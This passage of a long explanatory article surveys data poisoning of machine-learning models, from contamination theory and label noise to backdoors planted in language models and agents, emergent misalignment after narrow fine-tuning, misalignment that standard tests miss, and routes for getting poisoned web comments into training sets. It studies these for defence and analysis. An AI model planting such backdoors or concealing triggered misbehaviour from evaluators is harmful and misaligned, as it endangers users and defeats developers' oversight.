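where G is the curvature of the clean test loss. For the mean, G = 2 and this comes to 100η², as in the table above. Pretraining could break each of the premises:

| Premise | How pretraining could break it |
|---|---|
| Training ends at a minimum of the average loss | It stops when the token budget runs out |
| The losses are analytic, and η only sets the proportions of the blend | Training has a cut-off whose best setting depends on η |
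| The clean loss curves upwards in every direction | Many directions are almost flat |
| The clean test loss is also at its minimum there | Training and test text differ, or training stopped early |

If the last premise fails, the test loss has a slope at the starting point, which adds a term in η. The experiment probably adds another such term, because with a fixed token budget, a model trained on 1% poison gets 1% less clean text than its unpoisoned counterpart.

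The theorem still holds when some directions are almost flat, as long as every curvature is positive, but only for sufficiently small η. If some curvatures are a hundred-millionth of the largest, the η² rule may apply only at contamination levels far below any that people test.

#### The heavy-tail explanation

Halder and colleagues explain the fractional exponents with a regression model simple enough to solve exactly. Its data have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. The learner limits extreme values at a cut-off τ. Raising τ preserves more of the signal but gives poisoned examples more leverage. If the lost signal shrinks as τ^(−b) and the effect of the poison grows as ητᶜ, the best cut-off makes the two equal, and the damage is then proportional to

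η^(2b/(b+c))

With b = 2 and c = 1, the exponent is 4/3. It reaches 2 only when b is infinite, which means that raising the cut-off recovers the lost signal faster than any power law.

The exponent also depends on how much data there is. Suppose the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). The exponent is 2 − 2/q when there are far more examples than parameters, and q/(q + 2) when the numbers of examples and parameters grow in a fixed ratio. For q = 2, these are 1 and 0.5. With ample data, poisoned examples affect every parameter, but only slightly because many clean examples dilute them. When data are scarce, most parameters are unaffected, but a poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones for any parameter it does affect. Simulations of the regression model matched both formulas.

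All of this is proved for the regression model, but it is only a hypothesis that language models behave the same way. In the proposed analogy, training time acts as the cut-off, because training fits steep directions quickly and flat ones slowly. Halder and colleagues measured the curvatures of one 168-million-parameter model and found the heavy tail their argument requires. The share of directions with curvature below x fell roughly as x^0.3, so lowering x a thousandfold reduced that share only about eightfold.

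The rest of the analogy depends on assumptions they did not test. The remaining clean signal and the poison must both follow power laws across the flat directions, and training length must be close to a crossover time that depends on η. With their default settings and the measured 0.3, the formula gives a = 1.13, but it is meant for the larger models, and they measured the tail on a small one.

Some of the exponents may also have a simpler explanation. At any one training length, the paper's own formula for language models is the sum of a term in η and a term in η². On a log-log plot, η + 50η² has a slope of 1.5 at η = 0.02, so over a limited range it could easily look like a fractional power law. Such a sum can't have a slope below 1 when both terms are positive, so the smaller models are harder to explain this way. Damage that levels off at high η could produce their slopes.

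### Random errors and systematic errors

In the example of the mean, every bad value was 10 units too high. If half were instead 10 units too high and half 10 units too low, their effects would cancel on average, so g = 0 and the estimate would be noisier but not systematically shifted. If clean values have a standard deviation of 1, then with 10,000 records and 1% contamination this noise adds about 0.0001 to the expected squared error, a hundredth of what the one-sided errors add. With only 100 records, it adds about 0.01, as much as the one-sided errors do. Collecting more data at the same η therefore reduces the error caused by random mistakes, but not the error caused by systematic ones.

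For labels, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, use a classical result about random flips between two classes. If each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the input, n records are worth about

n(1 − 2η)²

clean ones. At η = 0.02, the hospital's 10,000 records are worth about 9,200. At 0.1 they are worth 6,400, and at 0.4 only 400. The result assumes that the learner corrects its loss for the known flip rate.

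Subramanyam and colleagues apply the same idea in a formula for language-model loss, where lower data quality acts like a smaller dataset. They tested it on translation and web text, using three dataset sizes and seven levels of injected noise, and found that the loss rose predictably and that moderate noise did limited harm. For small η, the extra loss in this formula grows in proportion to η rather than η². This is compatible with the analyticity barrier because the barrier concerns the bias that remains with unlimited data, while random noise raises the loss only because data are limited.

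The table compares four faults, each affecting 10% of a file of 10,000 records.

| Fault | Approximate effect | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped at random | Worth about 6,400 clean records | Yes |
| Labels wrong for one type of patient | The model learns the wrong answer for that type | No |
| One value missing at random | 9,000 records if engineers drop incomplete ones | Yes |
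| Random extra copies | At least 9,000 distinct records, some with extra weight | Yes |

Random label noise is more harmful when one class is rare. If 7% of patients have sepsis and 10% of all labels flip, the false sepsis labels (9.3% of patients) outnumber the correct ones (6.3%). A model that fits the noisy labels perfectly then gives a patient with a true risk of 5% a score of 14%. This makes no difference if the alarm threshold is 50%, because these flips never move a risk across 50%. But a hospital might well prefer a threshold of 10% for a deadly illness, and then the patient sets off a false alarm.

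Errors in one direction also shift the halfway point. If doctors miss 30% of sepsis cases at random and never diagnose sepsis in patients who don't have it, the model learns 0.7 times the true risk. A patient with a 60% risk scores 42%, and more data with the same errors won't correct that. Errors concentrated in one group harm that group even more, as when relabelled mild cases made the hospital's model miss 43% of sepsis cases.

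Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on ML-Model Performance*, ran controlled tests of faults like these. They took real tables, cleaned several by hand, and then damaged the training data, the test data or both by set amounts. They tested 15 algorithms, five each for classification, regression and clustering (grouping records without labels). To create missing values, they overwrote random entries with an impossible value, such as −1 for an age. For label errors in classification, they swapped labels for a random wrong class. For duplicates, they copied random rows while keeping the class proportions fixed. These faults are all random, which makes the tests repeatable but leaves out the systematic errors that more data can't fix.

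Filling missing entries with an impossible value such as −1 avoids discarding incomplete rows, but it adds bad data. If each of 20 columns is missing 10% of its entries independently, only about 12% of rows are complete, so dropping the others would leave some 1,200 records out of 10,000. But putting −1 in a tenth of the haemoglobin entries lowers the column's mean from 13.6 to 12.1. A decision tree can separate the −1s from the real readings with one split, while a linear model has to treat them as extremely low haemoglobin.

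Duplicating every record the same number of times leaves the average loss unchanged, so it does no harm to a learner that minimises that average. Uneven copying gives some records more weight. A record that appears 100 times in a file of 10,000 has 1% of the weight in the average, so a single mistake in it has the same effect as 100 bad records (k = 100). Copies that appear in both the training and test sets also make the test too easy.

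### Dropping a few records

An analyst usually doesn't know which records are bad, but can check whether the conclusion depends on a few of them. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the small set of records whose removal would change a result the most. Testing every set is impractical because there are about a billion ways to drop 4 records out of 400, which would take over 33 years at one second per analysis.

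They use influence functions instead:

1. Give every record a weight of 1, and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight changes. This rate is the record's influence score.
2. Sort the scores and pick the records that push the result furthest in the direction of interest.
3. Add up their scores to predict the effect of removing them all.
4. Repeat the analysis without those records to check the prediction.

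One example is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original estimate was that access to the loans reduced business profits by 4.55 dollars per fortnight (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence score of 4.95, enough to reverse the sign, and removing it did change the estimate to +0.4. That isn't very surprising, since the original estimate was already indistinguishable from zero. More strikingly, removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

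Removing a small fraction of the data can reverse a result even when the sample is large and the standard error is small. Suppose a million measurements follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero. Removing the highest 1% of measurements lowers the mean by about 0.027 and makes it negative. A larger sample would shrink the standard error but not the effect of removing 1%. This sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of the influence scores, and it can occur when nothing is wrong with the data or the model. In a study of cash transfers, Broderick and colleagues found that trimming outliers did not necessarily reduce this sensitivity. Other results in their examples held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

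The prediction in step 3 assumes that each record's effect stays the same as others are removed. This works for small sets of removed records. In ordinary linear regression, the true effect of removing a record is its predicted effect divided by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how unusual its inputs are. At h = 0.01 the error is negligible, but at h = 0.9 the true effect is ten times the prediction. If all the evidence about one input comes from a few patients, removing them leaves that input's weight undetermined, and the approximation is useless. The method also requires a result that changes smoothly with the weights, which excludes decision trees.

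*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to gene activity. It adds that the approximation can fail when many records must be removed, but that a result requiring so many removals is not fragile in the relevant sense. This is reasonable unless the approximation has exaggerated the number. A reversal when the analysis is repeated in step 4 shows that the finding is fragile, but a damaging set may still exist even if the search finds none.

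### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, is much harder to analyse in terms of small shifts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

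Later work has reproduced it with other models and data, but the rates vary widely:

- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a repeat of the GPT-4o experiment in which misalignment rose on all six tests, by 23.1 percentage points on deception and by 13.4 on a general alignment test. It also cites earlier work that found no effect at all from insecure code in another model, Qwen3-32B.
- In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.
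- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes sets of 6,000 questions in several fields with deliberately bad advice as the answers. All of them caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, which is bad news for anyone hoping to catch such data by reading samples.

The formula −ηH⁻¹g is little help here because η, the fraction of bad data, depends on which data we count. It is 1 for the fine-tuning set, where every example is flawed, and almost zero for everything the model was trained on. The local approximation does suggest how narrow data could have broad effects. A small shift d in the parameters changes the loss on any question by roughly the dot product of d and that question's gradient. Training on code can therefore change answers about ethics if the gradients for the code and the ethics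 questions overlap, and inspecting the code would not reveal that overlap.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted models' internal activity in moderately to highly similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The activity on test prompts before fine-tuning also helped predict how well aligned the answers to them would be afterwards. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce a better-aligned model that fitted the narrow data equally well.

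*Persona Features* proposes a more specific explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens internal features that represent a type of character, and the model then answers every question as that character. The results with Llama are partly consistent with this. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, taken from the model before fine-tuning, cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The direction still had an effect after fine-tuning, but about half of the misaligned answers remained.

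*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* attributes the change to training for too long. It covers models from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters and finds that those with better initial alignment deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). This may be partly an artefact, since a model that starts with a high score has more room to drop. Both accounts can be right, because one concerns when the change happens and the other concerns what changes.

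*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) emphasizes the role of the data. Its medical, sports and financial advice datasets had similar effects, but these generally differed from the effects of insecure code. If that is right, "emergent misalignment" may refer to several different changes, and a single explanation may not cover them all.

Model size doesn't seem to protect against harmful fine-tuning data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour significantly more readily.

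Diluting flawed data appears to work mainly because it hides the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 models looked aligned on the standard questions at every mixing ratio. When the instructions placed the same questions in a coding context, misaligned answers appeared, and they became more common as η, the share of insecure code, grew. The coding context acted much like a backdoor's trigger, exposing behavior that the standard test missed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern.

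## Poisoning by a few chosen examples

An attacker chooses what the bad records contain and in which situations the model's behavior should change. Making a model worse at everything requires outweighing a great deal of good data, but making it misbehave only in one rare situation may be much easier, because the good data may contain no examples of that situation.

### Four aims

| Aim | Hospital example | Does an ordinary accuracy test reveal it? |
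|---|---|---|
| General degradation | The sepsis model makes more errors on all kinds of patients | Yes, if the test labels are right |
| A chosen input | The model misses sepsis in one particular patient | Almost never |
| A subgroup | The model misses mild sepsis | Only if someone scores that group separately, with correct labels |
| A backdoor | The model withholds its flag whenever a record contains a certain unusual entry | Only if the test records contain that entry |

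Altering a single record can be enough to change the prediction for one chosen input, as with the nearest-neighbour learner. Poisoning a subgroup takes more altered records, as in the relabelling of the hospital's mild sepsis cases. A model with a backdoor flags a patient when the trigger is absent but not when it is present, so whoever controls the trigger decides when the model fails.

The idea is older than language models. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published attacks on support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. They calculated which poisoned point would raise the model's error the most. In 2017 Gu and colleagues built a backdoor that made an image classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small mark was present. The same year, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned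 images.

### 250 documents

Earlier work on language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could supply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describes it as the largest study of data poisoning to date.

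The experiment used 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for using a computing budget well. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. Each combination of model size and data amount was trained with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, using three random seeds for each number. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

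The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the phrase, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of text. Gibberish is hard to predict and so has high perplexity, and the researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the fraction fell more than twentyfold while the result stayed the same. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. The threshold for this behaviour is between 100 and 250 documents, but there is no evidence that it is the same for other behaviours or training methods.

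A second set of experiments gave different numbers. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, across poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%. It did not matter whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. But when the poisoned batches contained only poisoned examples, a strong backdoor required four batches, or about 4,100 examples. Concentrated poison was less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and packing the examples together gives it fewer.

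The attack needed fewer poisoned examples in the fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on the language-switching task through OpenAI's public service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples).

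The number of poisoned examples needed is only nearly constant. In fine-tuning, a fitted formula has it growing with log log n, so a hundredfold increase in GPT-3.5's data would add about five examples. The formula deserves little weight because many others would fit, and it predicts 32 to 37 examples at the 80% mark, but the observed range was 50 to 90. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a far larger effect than the amount of data. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

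### Why the count matters more than the fraction

Halder and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text. They found that damage grows with the fraction of training text that is poisoned, so the same bad documents do less harm in a larger body of text. Souly and colleagues measured what a model does after a trigger, and found that more clean text barely helps against backdoors. The two findings are compatible because they concern different effects of poisoning.

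The difference may arise because the formula d ≈ −ηH⁻¹g assumes that changing the parameters in any direction raises the clean loss, with curvature H. But some change to the parameters might affect only the model's response to the trigger. No clean document contains the trigger, so the clean loss would be flat in that direction. The only term that varies would then be η times the loss on the poisoned documents, and the location of its minimum does not depend on η.

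A model trained to that minimum would learn the backdoor from any number of poisoned documents. Real training stops much sooner. In a single pass, each poisoned document moves the weights once, so the total movement depends on k, and the clean documents in between do little to reverse it. The argument is idealised, since real parameters rarely serve only one purpose. A penalty on large weights would also make η matter again, because it pulls the parameters back even where the clean data do not. Still, the argument fits the earlier stability bound for gradient descent with a constant step, which did not shrink as the training set grew.

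Backdoors may not be the only case. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. There was no trigger. They report the results by poison fraction, but each model had about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so it is easy to work out the amount of poison:

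| Parameters | Poison fraction | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned examples had similar effects, although the larger model had eleven times as much clean text. When poison made up 0.01% of each model's training text, the shifts were 9.5 and 17.6 points. Model size and the amount of data increased together, so part of this pattern could be because larger models learn faster, but the number of poisoned examples clearly predicts the effect better than their fraction.

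More clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer in German under a certain condition. Ten passes over 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced the behaviour 0% of the time, and 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced it at most 4% of the time. But 500 poisoned examples were enough to produce it when mixed with 100,000 clean ones, though 400 were not. In one run of a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, a mixture of 2,500 poisoned and 97,500 clean examples produced the behaviour 92% of the time.

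This effect has a limit. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data made the attack less successful once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. This is hard to reconcile with the Pythia runs, where spreading out the poisoned examples made the attack more efficient. The count is a better summary than the fraction, but the mixture and batch size also matter, and no single number separates safe datasets from unsafe ones.

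### What this implies about stability

If an algorithm is uniformly stable with β ≤ C/n, replacing k of its n training records changes the loss on any input by at most 2Ck/n. The backdoor results allow an estimate of how large C would have to be. Let the loss be the probability that the model does what the attacker wants on a triggered input.

1. In the GPT-3.5 runs with n = 100,000, at most 90 poisoned examples raised this probability from about 0 to more than 0.8.
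2. If the bound holds, 0.8 ≤ 2C × 90/100,000, so C is at least 444.
3. For ridge regression with the earlier settings, C was 2, and 90 bad records could have changed the loss by at most 0.0036.

The numbers are more extreme for pretraining. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 155 million documents and the 600-million-parameter model on about 7 million. If 250 poisoned documents also raised the probability of gibberish by 0.8, C must be at least 250,000 for the larger model and 11,000 for the smaller. A modest C would rule out such a large change from so few documents, so these learners lack that kind of stability. Because C has to grow with the dataset, β does not appear to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

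This is an inference, since Souly and colleagues did not measure β. It rests on several premises, and they are not equally secure.

The bound compares a poisoned model with a clean one, whereas the pretraining experiments compare the same model with and without the trigger. The inference therefore holds only if a clean model behaves normally when given the trigger. This is very likely, since even models trained with 100 poisoned documents did. Random variation in training is not a plausible explanation either, because the three seeds gave similar results.

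The premise that the bound must hold for every input is easier to dispute. Uniform stability covers strings that no ordinary user would type, and a developer might reasonably require stability only on inputs that occur in practice. A backdoor would violate that weaker property only if its trigger occurred naturally in people's requests.

The inference also applies only to these training procedures. A network trained with strong clipping, heavy penalties or much smaller steps might be stable but less accurate.

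The algorithm may well remain stable in the average case. If 500 of the 155 million documents are poisoned, a randomly chosen document has about a three-in-a-million chance of being one of them, and removing it still leaves 499, which is more than enough to poison the model. An engineer could remove random documents and retrain for years without seeing the model change or learning what 250 chosen documents can do.

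### Backdoors in agents

Producing gibberish and switching languages are very simple behaviours, and an attacker would usually want something more useful. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning particular tasks during instruction tuning, offers some support for the objection that such results don't carry over to more complex behaviours. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate fell steadily as the text the attacker wanted the model to produce got longer.

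Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, aimed for a more dangerous result, an agent that runs a command of the attacker's choosing when it meets the trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text. All later training used clean data: example answers, ranked pairs of answers, and finally practice on tasks that a program could score.

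With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the attack worked on 92.7% of test requests at the largest size. A request counted as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The success rate per attempt was 50.9%. The trigger was a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's own request, which makes the objection about unrealistic inputs much weaker. It also worked in versions that did not appear in the poisoned documents. A rare, artificial trigger that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent worked on only 10.5% of requests.

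The simplicity objection holds for the figure of 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents with all three model sizes, and the finished agents produced the command 0.0% of the time. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced it on 1.4% of requests. A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponded to around 500,000 documents.

At smaller doses, the success rate did not clearly depend on either the number of poisoned documents or their fraction of the training data. With the artificial trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models of increasing size, each trained on more clean text than the last. Each rate comes from a single run, and even at the full dose, three runs of the largest model gave rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

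So the number of documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour, and an organisation can't treat 250 as a general threshold. The inference about stability still holds, because uniform stability covers every behaviour and fails if a tiny fraction of the training data can plant even one.

### Later training

Developers usually train a model further on cleaner data after pretraining, and this can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly. After five poisoned batches, it fell roughly with the logarithm of training time. Backdoors that started equally strong faded at different rates, depending on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on up to 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero.

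Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The researchers gave the language-switching models examples of German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. The examples did not have to contain the trigger, but whoever wrote them had to know what kind of behaviour to train against.

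Graf and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, removed much of their planted preference. At the highest poison fraction, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

The agents showed the opposite trend with size. After all the clean training, the naturally occurring trigger worked 13.1% of the time in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The three clean stages had almost no effect on the largest model's backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. One possible explanation is that clean training overwrites only behaviour that comes up during that training. A mild preference between two companies affects ordinary conversation, which instruction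 tuning changes a great deal, while a response to a particular trigger may never come up. Nobody has tested this directly, and the experiments also differ in their models, data and measures of success.

Nor does a success rate near zero mean that the backdoor has gone. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned two successive stages of training after pretraining. In the first, the model learned from example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. For Qwen3-1.7B, with direct training on the pairs in the second stage, the results were:

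| Poisoned refusal examples, stage 1 | Poisoned pairs, stage 2 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Clean training in the second stage appeared to remove the backdoor completely. But a small amount of poisoned data in that stage brought it back, and poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning the second alone. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed poisoning budget of 1.5% across the two stages is more effective than using it all in one. The budgets aren't strictly comparable, because the percentages for the two stages refer to different datasets. The 0.5% in the first stage is about 22 examples out of 4,500 refusals.

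The interaction was stronger in another version of the second stage, where the pairs first train a separate reward model that then scores the language model's answers. Poisoning 5% of the pairs and poisoning the first stage each had almost no effect alone, but together they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, though Qwen3-1.7B resisted it. A team that tested each attack separately would have judged both harmless. A clean stage between the two poisoned ones largely suppressed the effect, so later training is a defence, but its strength depends on every stage being clean.

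### From a web page to a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training data. An outsider would have to publish the examples and get them through collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models, to estimate how likely this is for comments posted on other people's web pages.

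| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | About 0.13% |

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the open pipeline used to build a dataset called Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live sites.

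A probability of 0.13% gives limited protection because the web is large. If an attacker tried pages at random, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. Among pages with one, the last two stages imply that about 6,300 comments would be needed. The filters are also not designed to recognise an attack. Pages with planted comments passed them 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2% of the time, a difference too small to offer much protection.

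Other parts of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. Only about 23% of the pages with comment sections allowed people to post without an account, and some of those sites probably block automated posting in ways that an archived page doesn't show. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the 250 documents in the pretraining study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would supply far less text than the attack that worked in that study. AI companies also use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

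Advertising was not a workable way to poison training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. When they ran the code on 10,000 pages, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents text extraction can't capture. The little text that appeared came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

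Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text to improve its quality, and this removes some kinds of poison more reliably than others. In Graf and colleagues' test, planted gibberish survived paraphrasing in only 1.2% of documents and an artificial trigger in 6.7%, but planted claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3%. This matters for the agent backdoors, where plain prose also worked best. Documents that stated the association this way were far more effective than imitations of conversations, at 92.7% against 3.2% for the largest model.

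### Why ordinary test scores miss backdoors

A standard test contains no triggers, so it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned Pythia model on eight common benchmarks, and its accuracy on each was within one percentage point of the original model's. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command.

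A poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one. In one comparison of two fine-tuned Llama models, the poisoned one answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly and the clean one only 50%. The poisoned training set was more varied, so it may have done less damage to the model's general abilities. A developer choosing between the two by score would have picked the model with the backdoor. The comparison used only 100 questions and one model of each kind, so it is weak evidence about poisoning in general.

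Setting aside part of the training data for testing doesn't solve the problem. If 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned, a random test set of 10,000 documents contains an average of 0.016 poisoned documents. If one is included, the model scores higher for predicting what the attacker wrote.

Testing only the pretrained model can miss the poisoning. With the artificial trigger, the largest of the agent models produced the command on only 0.4% of requests just after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the format of a conversation. After the first stage of clean training, it did so on 13.1%.

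Tests designed to find poisoning do better. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents an audit for models poisoned on one task. Given the task to examine, it detected between 61 and 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the random seed. When it also had to find the task, it identified the right one for 53 to 56 of them. It did worst on the smallest poison budget, identifying 11 or 12 of 36 models with a budget of 10, compared with 21 to 23 of 36 with a budget of 50. Many of the models it missed had weak backdoors. Where the attack worked at least 60% of the time, it detected 45 to 49 of 53 models. It flagged only one of 30 clean models. A clean result from such an audit lowers the probability of a strong backdoor of the kind it looks for, but is little evidence about other kinds.

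### Public campaigns

Some people are openly trying to poison AI training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that began in January 2026. It gives website owners links to an endless stream of faulty material, such as code with logic errors, for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its organisers want to damage machine intelligence, which they regard as a threat to humanity. At the launch, nobody knew how many sites would take part or how easily companies could filter the material out.

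*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines whether such material would survive the filtering that developers apply to text and code. It covers Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", programs that generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time, and notes that nobody had previously measured the output of deployed tools like these. Even material that survives may have little effect, because Poison Fountain aims to degrade models generally. That depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, and the rest of the web dilutes it. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, but a hidden trigger is of little use in a campaign meant to make models fail visibly.

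*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin propaganda websites that publish enormous numbers of articles, probably in part to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of an archive that adds about 2 billion items in each monthly release, but it could matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

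A page can be in the archive without being used to train a model. DFRLab tested for signs of training by giving Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of known articles and checking whether it could continue them. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but it could not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most of the Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so the test couldn't show whether they had any effect.

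DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models. The first claim is reasonable if "compromised" means that the data contain propaganda. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because a model that can reproduce an article does not necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about the subject.

Some apparent cases of poisoned training data involve no training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes how a journalist published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours, which is too fast for training, so they had almost certainly found the page through a web search. A company can block a bad site from its chatbot's search results immediately, but removing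 what a model has learned from that site takes further training, or even starting from scratch.

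## Guarantees against a limited number of poisoned examples

A developer who suspects poisoning usually can't tell which records are bad. For some learning algorithms, there is a proof that the developer doesn't need to know, as long as the attacker changed no more than a certain number of records. These proofs hold whatever the attacker put in those records.

### Prediction stability

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who sees the clean training set and the target patient, and then replaces up to ηn records. Let S be an honest sample, (x, y) a new patient from the same source, and S′ any training set that differs from S in at most ηn records. They define two probabilities:

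- Instability is the probability that some S′ changes the prediction, so that A(S′)(x) ≠ A(S)(x). A learner is prediction-stable at level σ if this probability is at most σ.
- Adversarial risk is the probability that some S′ makes the prediction wrong, so that A(S′)(x) ≠ y.

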